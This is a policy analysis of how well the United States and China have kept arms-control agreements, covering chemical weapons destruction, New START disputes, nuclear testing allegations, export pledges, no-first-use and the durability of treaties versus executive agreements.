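Political commitments are easier to stretch. The Federation of American Scientists notes that in 2020 the Trump administration announced it would "reinterpret" the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary export arrangement, so that it could sell armed drones to more countries. The federation also argues that a nuclear cruise missile still being developed for the navy would break a pledge the United States made in the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991.

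### Chemical and biological weapons

The United States declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest stockpile after Russia's. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave it until April 2007 to destroy them, with a possible extension to April 2012. By 2012 it had destroyed about 90 per cent. It finished in July 2023, almost six years after Russia.

Much of the delay came from safety concerns and local politics. People living near depots in Kentucky and Colorado objected to incinerators, Congress ordered the army to find another method, and the new plants took years to build. The United States warned in 2006 that it expected to miss the 2012 deadline, and in 2011 the other members agreed to let the work continue, with extra reporting. International inspectors watched the destruction throughout.

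Missing the deadline was still a failure to comply, even though it was public and brought no obvious military advantage. Separately, the law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, which one member can demand if it suspects another of cheating. The United States would probably object if Russia or China passed the same law.

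The closest thing to a secret American violation was a set of biological defence projects that the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001. In one, the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and tested it with harmless material. The government said the work was defensive and therefore legal. Some arms-control specialists disagreed, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons designed to deliver germs as well as the germs themselves. The projects were tiny compared with Biopreparat, but they show that the United States has also kept legally doubtful work from its treaty partners.

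### Converted launchers

New START allowed each side to remove launchers and bombers from the count by converting them so that they could no longer use nuclear weapons. The United States disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic-missile submarines and converted 41 B-52 bombers. In February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect, Russia said it could not confirm that the 56 tubes and 41 bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. It also objected that the United States had relabelled four silos as training silos. If all 101 tubes, bombers and silos had counted, the American total would have been 901, against a limit of 800.

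Washington replied that it had followed the treaty's procedures, which did not require a conversion to be permanent. The two sides discussed the complaint for years without settling it.

Later events supported Russia's claim that the submarine tube conversions were reversible. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the tubes, with work to start only after 1 March 2026, by which time New START and its limits would have expired. But the Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take months if not years, so the United States could not have used the tubes to exceed the treaty's limits quickly.

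### The 2025 announcement on nuclear testing

The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since September 1992. It maintains its warheads with computer models and subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Russia and China also say they observe a moratorium, though neither has defined what it counts as a test.

On 30 October 2025, about an hour before meeting President Xi in South Korea, President Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Axios' *U.S. will start testing nuclear bombs after three-decade hiatus, Trump says* (2025) quotes him as saying he "HATED to do it, but had no choice".

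It was unclear what Trump had ordered. In *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump’s Remarks*, Moniz, a former energy secretary, wrote that the phrase seemed to refer to Russia's recent tests of new delivery systems. Three days after the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions". But in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that Trump had meant Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield.

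An analysis from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, shows that the tests the United States might want to match differ greatly in size. Washington suspects Russia of conducting very small experiments, of a kind that might release as much energy as two kilograms of TNT. It accuses China of a test in June 2020 and puts the yield at ten tons or more, at least 5,000 times as much. The international monitoring organisation says it cannot tell from its data what caused the tremors that day.

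No American nuclear explosion has followed so far. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimated that preparing a contained underground test would take at least 36 months. The administration's 2027 budget request had no line for testing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026), although a Senate committee has asked for a briefing on readiness to test. In September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests.

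Diplomacy has not settled the question either. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. The presidents' November statement from Shenzhen, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention testing.

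A new American nuclear test would not violate a treaty in force, because the CTBT has never taken effect and the moratorium is only a political commitment. As a signatory, the United States has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but a state can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. The first Trump administration said it did not intend to ratify the treaty, so a later administration could argue that the duty has lapsed.

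The announcement has already weakened the moratorium by making American restraint depend on what the US government believes other countries are doing. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, points out that nobody has independently confirmed the American accusations. If they are wrong, the United States would be retaliating for something that had not happened, and Putin has said that Russia would respond in kind to an American test.

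The military case for testing is also weak. The Hoover analysis found that no American official had given a technical reason for it. The United States has conducted 1,030 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by Russia and 45 by China, so a new round of testing would probably teach its rivals more than it taught American scientists. In 2023 the head of the NNSA proposed an alternative in which countries would bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments to check that none produced a nuclear yield.

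### Who would do the checking?

Governments need specialists to negotiate agreements, carry them out and judge whether others are complying, and the United States has lost many of them since 2025. In July 2025 the State Department laid off about 1,350 people and, counting voluntary departures, expected to lose nearly 3,000, according to Defense One's *State Department lays off 1,350 employees* (2025). Only some of them worked on arms control, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* reports that the department eliminated its entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team. A letter from Democratic members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. John Garamendi, cited reports that senior experts on nuclear testing, verification and chemical weapons had also left.

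The State Department also merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) reports that current and former officials said this would probably reduce the government's capacity. One assistant secretary now does the work of two, and the under secretary oversees five bureaus instead of three, including those for counterterrorism and narcotics.

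DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, defended the merger as "long overdue", telling senators that the two bureaus had often been at odds. The old structure did have problems, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that the 1999 plan for a strong under secretary was never fully realised. But a better structure does not replace experts who have left. An official writing anonymously in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) said that the layoffs had hit one weapons office while sparing equivalent offices in the same bureau, which suggests that the cuts were not carefully planned.

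The NNSA, which maintains American warheads and develops technology for verifying treaties, recovered more quickly. It fired about 300 people in February 2025, then reversed all but 27 of the dismissals. More than 130 others accepted an offer to resign, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Energy Department to Reshuffle Warhead Budgets* puts the total loss at about 8 per cent of staff. In April 2026 the agency's head told a Senate hearing it planned to hire about 100 people, according to Office of Sen. Patty Murray's *Senator Murray Presses Administration Officials on Trump Pitch to Bloat War Budget*.

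The US budget also shows little sign that the country is retreating from verification. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

| NNSA programme | 2026 budget | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $20.4 billion | $27.4 billion | +35% |
| Nonproliferation and arms control, including treaty verification | $212 million | $214 million | +1% |
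| Research on detecting nuclear activity | $809 million | $819 million | +1% |
| Securing nuclear material worldwide | $525 million | $391 million | −26% |

The NNSA attributes the 26 per cent cut to money left over from 2026. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes plans to refurbish a Texas site for testing ways to verify warheads under future treaties. But a House committee has proposed giving the NNSA's nonproliferation account 13 per cent less than the agency requested.

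Intelligence offices have shrunk as well. CBS News reported plans to cut the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) from about 2,000 employees in February 2025 to about 1,300. ODNI also scaled back its centre on weapons proliferation, saying another of its offices already covered the subject. ODNI coordinates the intelligence agencies but does not run the spy satellites, so these cuts do not necessarily affect what the United States can see. But they may leave fewer people to combine the evidence and decide whether it shows a violation.

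The United States therefore seems to have lost more of its ability to negotiate and judge compliance than of its ability to detect violations. Now that New START is gone, the damage may not show until Washington wants a new treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) argues that the country has lost the trained people, routines and professional relationships a government needs before talks begin.

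### A promise worth one presidency?

This record can be read as showing that American conduct is predictable. Presidents argue publicly for leaving a treaty, often for years, and then give notice. This gives a rival time to prepare, which a secret violation would not. The United States installed the first interceptors that the ABM Treaty would have banned in 2004, two years after withdrawing. Congress and the press also make it hard for an administration to cheat quietly, as the fight over the broad interpretation showed.

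On the other reading, an American promise lasts only until a president who opposes it takes office. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes the argument that Russia and China no longer trust American commitments after the United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the INF Treaty in 2019. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every treaty the United States belongs to, with recommendations on which to leave. DiNanno told senators that he would have argued against New START even if the two sides could have extended it again.

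Taken literally, the charge is exaggerated. The ABM Treaty lasted through six presidents before George W. Bush withdrew from it, and the INF Treaty lasted through five before Trump withdrew. But Trump left two arms-control treaties within 16 months, and Republican presidents made all three withdrawals. A rival can often foresee a US withdrawal, but it can't prevent one by complying, as the end of the ABM Treaty showed.

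The risk of an American exit also makes cheating more attractive to the other side. If there is a one-in-three chance in each four-year term that the United States will leave an agreement whatever its rival does, the agreement has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving any given year. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a rival with a discount factor of 0.9 would then value future cooperation as if the factor were about 0.81. In the example with a small gain from cheating, the yearly detection rate needed to deter that rival would rise from 11 to 23 per cent.

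## How well has China kept its agreements?

China has never accepted a treaty cap on its nuclear forces, so nobody knows how well it would keep one. Its record consists of other commitments, most of them to refrain from activities that outsiders have trouble detecting. It is party to three treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and has made political commitments on arms exports, commercial hacking, nuclear testing and the first use of nuclear weapons. Its best-documented breaches are missile exports in the early 1990s. It has since curbed its nuclear exports considerably. The most serious recent allegation is that China conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020, but the public evidence does not establish whether it did.

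### Three treaties and few inspectors

China joined the NPT in 1992 as one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises. The treaty lets China keep its arsenal but forbids it to help other countries get nuclear weapons. It also calls for good-faith negotiations on ending the arms race but sets no weapons limit or deadline, so China's build-up does not clearly violate it.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit only civil facilities that China has volunteered, and they have reported no diversion of nuclear material there. This is a weak test of compliance, because the treaty does not require China to open its weapons plants. China has also become more secretive. It has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the IAEA since 2017, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Those reports were voluntary,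 but they would be useful now because China is building two reactors that could produce plutonium for weapons. China says both are civilian.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors more access. China declared former production sites but no remaining stockpile, and OPCW inspectors regularly visit its chemical industry. The OPCW has never publicly accused China of a violation. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria as the countries that Washington said had failed to uphold the convention. The United States has since become more suspicious of China, and at an OPCW meeting in November 2024 it raised concerns about China's interest in toxins and drug-based agents.

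The American charges about biological weapons are more serious. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) separates "violations" from "concerns", where the facts or the law remain uncertain. On biological weapons, it puts Russia and North Korea under "violations" and China under "concerns".

According to the department, China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production in Beijing and Lingbao. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, so if this is right, the programme continued for several years after China promised not to have one. China has filed the convention's annual declarations since 1989 without mentioning the two sites or admitting to a programme. The department says it lacks enough information to judge whether China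 dismantled the programme. It is also concerned about toxin research at military medical institutes, which could serve defence or attack.

The United States was right about the Soviet biological programme when the Soviet Union was denying it, so its charges against China deserve attention. But a senior defector and later the Russian president confirmed the main accusation against the Soviet Union. Nobody comparable has confirmed the charges against China, and the convention has no inspectors to check them.

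### Missiles for Pakistan

China's export pledges were easier to test, since foreign intelligence agencies could watch the buyers as well as the seller. In the early 1980s China began selling nuclear materials abroad without international safeguards, "mainly to earn hard currency", according to a 1983 US intelligence estimate quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). China had not yet joined the NPT, so these sales broke no treaty promise. It also helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and sold missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

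The dispute over missiles centred on the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile that Pakistan wanted. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary export arrangement that the United States and its allies set up in 1987, restricts missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China advertised the M-11 as carrying a heavier load just under 300 kilometres, and argued that the guidelines did not cover it. The United States replied that the missile would fly further with a lighter load.

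Washington imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies in June 1991 and lifted them in March 1992, after Beijing promised in writing to observe the guidelines. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Pakistan began to receive complete M-11 missiles from China that November, and some analysts see the deliveries as retaliation for the sale.

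The United States imposed a second round of sanctions in August 1993, this time for M-11 parts. China maintained that it had kept its word. In October 1994 the two governments settled the argument over range with a joint statement in which China agreed not to export missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. That wording covered the M-11 whatever load it carried, and the United States again lifted sanctions.

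The United States penalized China less severely than the evidence allowed. For years, the Clinton administration avoided formally finding that complete missiles had reached Pakistan, a finding that would have triggered heavier sanctions under US law. It made the finding in November 2000 and immediately waived the penalties on China. In return, China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons.

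China's nuclear exports followed a similar course, with a better result. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The State Department found no evidence that China's leaders had knowingly approved the sale and imposed no sanctions. In May 1996 China pledged not to assist nuclear facilities not under international safeguards, and the next year it agreed to start no new nuclear projects with Iran.

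| Chinese promise | What followed, according to the United States |
|---|---|
| 1992: observe the missile-export guidelines | M-11 missiles and parts went to Pakistan |
| 1994: export no missiles in the M-11's class or above | The state stopped transferring complete missile systems, but parts and technology still flowed |
| 1996: give no help to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities | The state ended its direct role, but some companies still traded |
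| 2000: give no help with nuclear-capable ballistic missiles | Chinese companies kept supplying Pakistan, Iran and others |

China also wrote its promises into domestic law. It issued rules on nuclear exports in 1997 and on missile exports in 2002, and passed a general export-control law in 2020. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree not to build reactors in countries that keep some nuclear facilities outside safeguards, as Pakistan does. China has taken on five reactor projects at Pakistan's Chashma site. The United States accepts the first two as legitimate because their contracts predate China's membership, but says the other three break the group's rules. China argues that its earlier agreements with Pakistan also cover those three.

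Companies and individuals account for most of the remaining Chinese supply to foreign missile or nuclear programmes. Between June 2023 and May 2025 the United States penalised Chinese firms at least eight times for supplying such programmes in Pakistan and Iran. In April 2026 the State Department said entities in China were Iran's primary source for a range of goods used in its ballistic missile programme.

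Specialists disagree about how far Beijing is responsible. The China scholar Lyle Goldstein, quoted in Defense Priorities' *China's missile, nuclear secrets still spreading despite promises of non-proliferation, report says* (2026), thinks the trade may well be illicit, because Beijing seems nervous about it. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, argued in 2017 that a government that makes no real effort for 20 years to stop such exports has in effect chosen to allow them. His argument is hard to rebut for the missile trade, because Washington asked Beijing to investigate specific cases in 2022 and most were unresolved a year later. A government with China's control over its economy could probably have closed more of them.

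### Pressure, image or belief?

Scholars have debated since the 1990s why China's conduct changed. The answer matters for future agreements because, if China's restraint depends on outside pressure, it may end when that pressure ends.

In his 1996 article "Learning Versus Adaptation", the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguished two ways a government can come to accept arms control. It *learns* if its leaders change their beliefs, for instance by coming to think that arms control can make their country safer. It *adapts* if they keep their old beliefs and change only their tactics, because refusing to sign has become more damaging. Johnston found that China had mostly adapted. Its leaders still saw security as a contest for relative power, and they joined agreements that required few sacrifices and improved their country's image.

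In *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, Evan Medeiros (2002) puts more weight on Washington, crediting two decades of American incentives and penalties with a "significant and enduring role" in changing Chinese policy. One incentive was a civil nuclear cooperation agreement the two countries concluded in 1985. Congress barred its implementation until the president certified China's conduct, which Clinton did in January 1998.

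American pressure worked much better on China's nuclear exports than on its missile exports. Medeiros explains the difference partly by how far China accepted the rules and whether its bureaucracy could carry them out. China had joined the NPT, a treaty with nearly universal membership, but a group of mostly Western suppliers had written the missile guidelines without China.

China also came under pressure from countries other than the United States. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, by Gill and Medeiros, traces China's decision to stop nuclear testing and sign the test ban in 1996. Japan froze its grant aid after a Chinese test in 1995, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about tests near their borders. After France finished its last series of tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. It held its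 final announced test that July and signed the ban in September, although its weapons scientists had deep misgivings about joining. Gill and Medeiros describe this as the first time China had accepted verifiable limits on its own weapons capabilities in a multilateral agreement.

Purely tactical motives don't easily explain this case, because the test ban restricted China's own weapons development. But it fits Johnston's argument about image well, and Johnston later used it as an example of a state giving in to avoid looking like an outcast.

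The two accounts are partly compatible. Johnston asks whether Chinese leaders changed their minds, while Medeiros asks who made them change course, so American pressure could have produced adaptation without learning. The accounts differ on what should happen when the pressure ends. If China only adapted, its exports should have revived as relations with Washington worsened. But the restraint should have lasted if, as Medeiros suggests, new laws, offices and specialists had become well established.

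China's restraint on nuclear exports by the state has lasted. Although relations with the United States have been poor since about 2018, the American government still reports that Beijing has ended its direct role. This does not prove that anyone's beliefs changed. China sold nuclear materials in the 1980s because it was short of foreign currency. It no longer is, and it may be keeping its promise out of self-interest, partly to avoid having more nuclear-armed neighbours.

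Less reassuringly, Medeiros also finds that American diplomacy taught Beijing to regard some of its pledges as political, to be kept while relations with Washington were good. China acted similarly towards the UN's voluntary register of arms sales. It had reported every year since the register began, but stopped in the late 1990s to protest that the United States had listed its own exports to Taiwan. A partner that treats promises this way may suspend one over a dispute unrelated to weapons.

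### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying for national security. It provided for a hotline and regular talks between ministers, but no inspections.

A government's promise not to hack networks to help companies compete is unusually hard to check. An investigator has to work out who broke into a network and whether a government directed them, then show that they meant to give a company an advantage. The motive may be unclear because the designs of a military aircraft, for example, could serve both an air force and a manufacturer. A government can therefore deny the break-in, its own involvement or the commercial motive.

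Private security firms recorded a sharp drop in intrusions. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American company FireEye examined 72 groups it believed were based in China. It saw them break into about 60 networks a month in early 2013, but fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused all of it.

FireEye offered several other explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which probably stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. The United States had also made the consequences of getting caught more serious. It indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014, and shortly before Xi's visit in 2015, officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

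The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Much of the work seems to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more skilful. If a security firm detects 60 per cent of clumsy intrusions but only 20 per cent of careful ones, and 100 clumsy intrusions a month give way to 45 careful ones, the firm will see a fall from 60 to 9. That is a fall of 85 per cent, when the real fall is 55 per cent. No one has published the figures needed to correct for this properly.

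The two governments reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017. In December 2018, the US Justice Department indicted two Chinese men for a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer networks, and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security. Senior American officials said China had broken its 2015 promise. China denied it. By then the two countries were in a trade war, which gave Washington a reason to publicise the charge, but the indictment was detailed and several allied governments made the same accusation.

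Most likely, China cut back for a time and changed its methods, mainly to avoid sanctions, and the pledge reflected this decision more than it caused it. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of future penalties gave China a reason to keep its promise. After the United States imposed broad tariffs in 2018 for several reasons, China had less to gain by keeping this particular promise.

### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

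China has said since July 1996 that it observes a moratorium on nuclear tests. *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion piece in the state newspaper China Daily, praises the 30-year moratorium as a sign of restraint and reliability. American officials began voicing doubts in 2019, mostly about activity at Lop Nur, the test site in north-western China. As late as April 2025, the U.S. Department of State recorded concern about the moratorium but reported no new issue in its unclassified findings.

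On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020, had tried to conceal it, and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026). China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing.

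The public evidence is a faint tremor. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from Lop Nur, about 450 miles away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

On the same day, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the test ban's monitoring network, reported that its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that level. The CTBTO therefore concluded that "with this data alone" nobody could assess the cause with confidence. Its coordinates for the two events are roughly 60 kilometres apart, though locations for such weak signals are imprecise.

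Independent seismologists were also cautious. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found that the pattern of waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak, only one station had recorded it well, and natural earthquakes can produce a similar pattern. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of verification, told the broadcaster NPR that the foundation could neither confirm nor deny a test (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). If the signal did come from a test, the explosion would have been equivalent to perhaps tens of tons of TNT, or much more if China had hidden its true size.

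Satellite images have not settled whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But the site is large, and two images of one part of it could easily miss a small underground test, so they concluded that the imagery neither supported nor disproved the charge.

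Other evidence is circumstantial. China has dug at least one new tunnel and put up new buildings at Lop Nur in recent years. Because it has conducted so few tests, it also has more to learn from another one than the United States does. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the accusation seriously for these reasons and because it may be based on secret intelligence. But the activity at Lop Nur would also be consistent with the kind of permitted experiments that the United States carries out in Nevada. The United States made its accusation three months after President Trump had called for American tests "on an equal basis", and DiNanno cited that announcement just before accusing China.

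The charge is therefore plausible but unproven. How likely it looks depends heavily on what one believed before seeing the evidence. Suppose an explosion is three times as likely as an earthquake to produce the pattern the station recorded. Someone who had put the chance of a secret test at 10 per cent should now raise it to 25 per cent, and someone who had put it at 50 per cent should raise it to 75. With clear recordings from many stations, the ratio might be 100 to 1, and even someone who started at 10 per cent would reach 92. Small violations rarely produce evidence that strong, so rivals who distrust each other can study the same data and still disagree.

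A ban on all tests makes this problem worse than a numerical limit does, because any self-sustaining chain reaction is a breach, however small. Some breaches might even be accidental. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that an American safety experiment in 1957 unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons.

The test ban treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but only once it is in force. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest two substitutes. The United States, Russia and China could visit one another's test sites, or governments could agree to permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under monitoring. The second idea would bring the rule closer to what the network can detect but give up the principle that nobody tests.

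Reciprocal visits to nuclear sites look more promising. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a CNN report that China first raised the idea, in meetings with American officials this year. This counts slightly in China's favour, because a government hiding a recent test would be taking some risk. But inspectors arriving more than six years after the alleged test might find nothing even if it took place. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the American detection experiment in Nevada in September focused on the kind of hidden test that Washington alleges.

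### No first use

Since its first nuclear test in October 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and it repeated the promise in its current defence policy. The United States and Russia make no such general promise, and Xinhua's text of the declaration the three presidents issued in November does not mention one.

Nobody can check in peacetime whether China would keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because its leaders would make that decision in a war. China has kept the promise for 62 years, but no other state has used a nuclear weapon in that time either, including those that reserve the right to strike first. The record therefore doesn't show whether China means what it says. The first clear evidence of a violation would be a nuclear attack.

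Outsiders can instead check whether China's forces suit the policy. For decades they did, because China had few weapons and stored its warheads away from its missiles, which suited it poorly for a surprise attack. Kristensen and colleagues believe that nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads are still in storage, and they doubt that Xi would hand them to a missile force whose commanders he has been purging for corruption.

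That evidence is becoming harder to interpret. China has built about 350 new silos, and the Pentagon says it has loaded more than 100 of them with missiles. It is also launching early-warning satellites and practising *launch on warning*, which means firing back once an attack is detected, before the missiles land. This would not break the pledge, since the other side would have fired first. But a force that can launch within minutes of a warning can also launch without one. A false alarm could also lead China to strike first while believing it was retaliating.

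There is also some doubt about what counts as first use. Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using them first if defeat in a war over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. This is a forecast by China's main rival, and Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that the government has departed from its no-first-use policy. They also expect China's threshold for using nuclear weapons to be high, because it would gain little from a nuclear strike in almost any war it might fight.

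China's incentives are a better reason to believe its no-first-use pledge than the pledge itself. China has invested heavily in conventional forces so that it will not need nuclear weapons to win, and using them first against the United States would risk retaliation from a far larger arsenal. These incentives are weakest when they matter most, in a losing war that China's leaders expect will remove them from power anyway. Keeping warheads in storage gives a rival some chance of noticing preparations in such a crisis, but the rival would lose much of that warning if China began to keep them on its missiles.

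## Does a ratified treaty bind longer than an executive agreement?

China's no-first-use pledge is a political commitment, so Beijing could drop it without breaking any law. Turning such a pledge into a ratified treaty would create a legal duty, but that duty might not last any longer than the pledge. In the United States, treaties approved by the Senate tend to outlast other agreements, probably in large part because presidents choose the treaty form for promises that are likely to last anyway. In practice, a president can leave a treaty without asking the Senate.

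### Four American routes

A president can make a *treaty* only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block one. Presidents usually make executive agreements instead, which do not need that two-thirds vote. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide written for Congress, cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of American international agreements are executive agreements.

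Executive agreements come in several kinds. A *congressional-executive agreement* rests on an ordinary law, which Congress can pass before or after the negotiations. A *sole executive agreement*, such as the 1973 accord that ended American participation in the Vietnam War, rests on the president's own constitutional powers. Presidents also make agreements under the authority of earlier treaties. Breaking a political commitment is legal but can still have political consequences.

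| Route | Who must approve | Legally binding? | Who can end it for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Yes | The president alone in practice, but the law is unsettled |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses | Yes | The president, unless Congress has limited that power; some scholars disagree |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | The president |
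| Political commitment | The president | No | The president |

Presidents have less choice over the form of an agreement when the subject is arms. Under a 1961 law, an agreement that obliges the United States to reduce or limit its arms in a militarily significant way must be either a treaty or authorised by an act of Congress. President Nixon took the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 to Congress, which authorised it by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it declared that presidents could make further arms-reduction agreements only as treaties. But the Congressional Research Service notes that a president may still be able to make non-binding commitments without the Senate.

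### Who can leave a treaty?

The US Constitution contains a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them. In the nineteenth century Congress and the president usually ended treaties together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Presidents began acting alone in 1899, when the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland, and this became normal over the following century.

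The best-known challenge came from Senator Barry Goldwater, who sued after President Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan without Congress's approval. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end a treaty, and no opinion won a majority. In 2002 a federal court also dismissed a suit by members of Congress over the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

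Defenders of presidential power compare treaties to senior officials, whom the Senate must confirm but the president can often dismiss without its consent. Their opponents compare treaties to statutes, which only a new law can repeal. According to Just Security, a legal journal, the mainstream view is that a president may withdraw from a treaty unilaterally if the withdrawal is lawful internationally and neither a statute nor the Senate's resolution of approval restricts it. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* that presidents have no general power to withdraw unilaterally, and that *Goldwater* settled only whether the courts would hear that case.

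In 2023 Congress passed the first law to restrict withdrawal from a treaty in advance, forbidding the president to take the United States out of NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. Three years earlier, the Justice Department had claimed that only the president can decide to leave a treaty and that Congress cannot interfere. No court has ruled on the conflict, and one might never do so, because a plaintiff would first have to show a personal injury from the withdrawal.

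Congress could pass a similar law for a future arms treaty. It might make a president hesitate, but Moscow or Beijing could not be confident that it would hold. In January 2026 the Trump administration withdrew from the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) notes that this reopened the old question of whether a president can withdraw from such a treaty alone, and raised the question of whether a later president could rejoin alone.

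### The difficulty as a signal

Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, argues that a president has reason to seek 67 Senate votes for a treaty, even if leaving it is about as easy as leaving an executive agreement. Because Senate approval takes time and political favours, a president who seeks it gives other countries evidence that the United States intends to comply.

Suppose a government that means to keep an agreement would put up to 10 units of political effort into getting it, while one that plans to drop it after a few years would put in at most 3. If ratification takes 5 units, only the first government will ratify, so a foreign partner can tell the two apart. If it takes 1, both will ratify, and the partner learns nothing. If it takes more than 10, even a sincere government will give up.

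Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, uses James Fearon's distinction between two ways a government can make a promise believable. It *sinks costs* when it gives up something it cannot get back, and *ties its hands* when it makes breaking the promise more damaging to itself later. A president's campaign for Senate approval of a treaty mostly sinks costs. The president cannot recover the time and favours whether the United States stays in the treaty or leaves, so having used them gives nobody a reason to stay.

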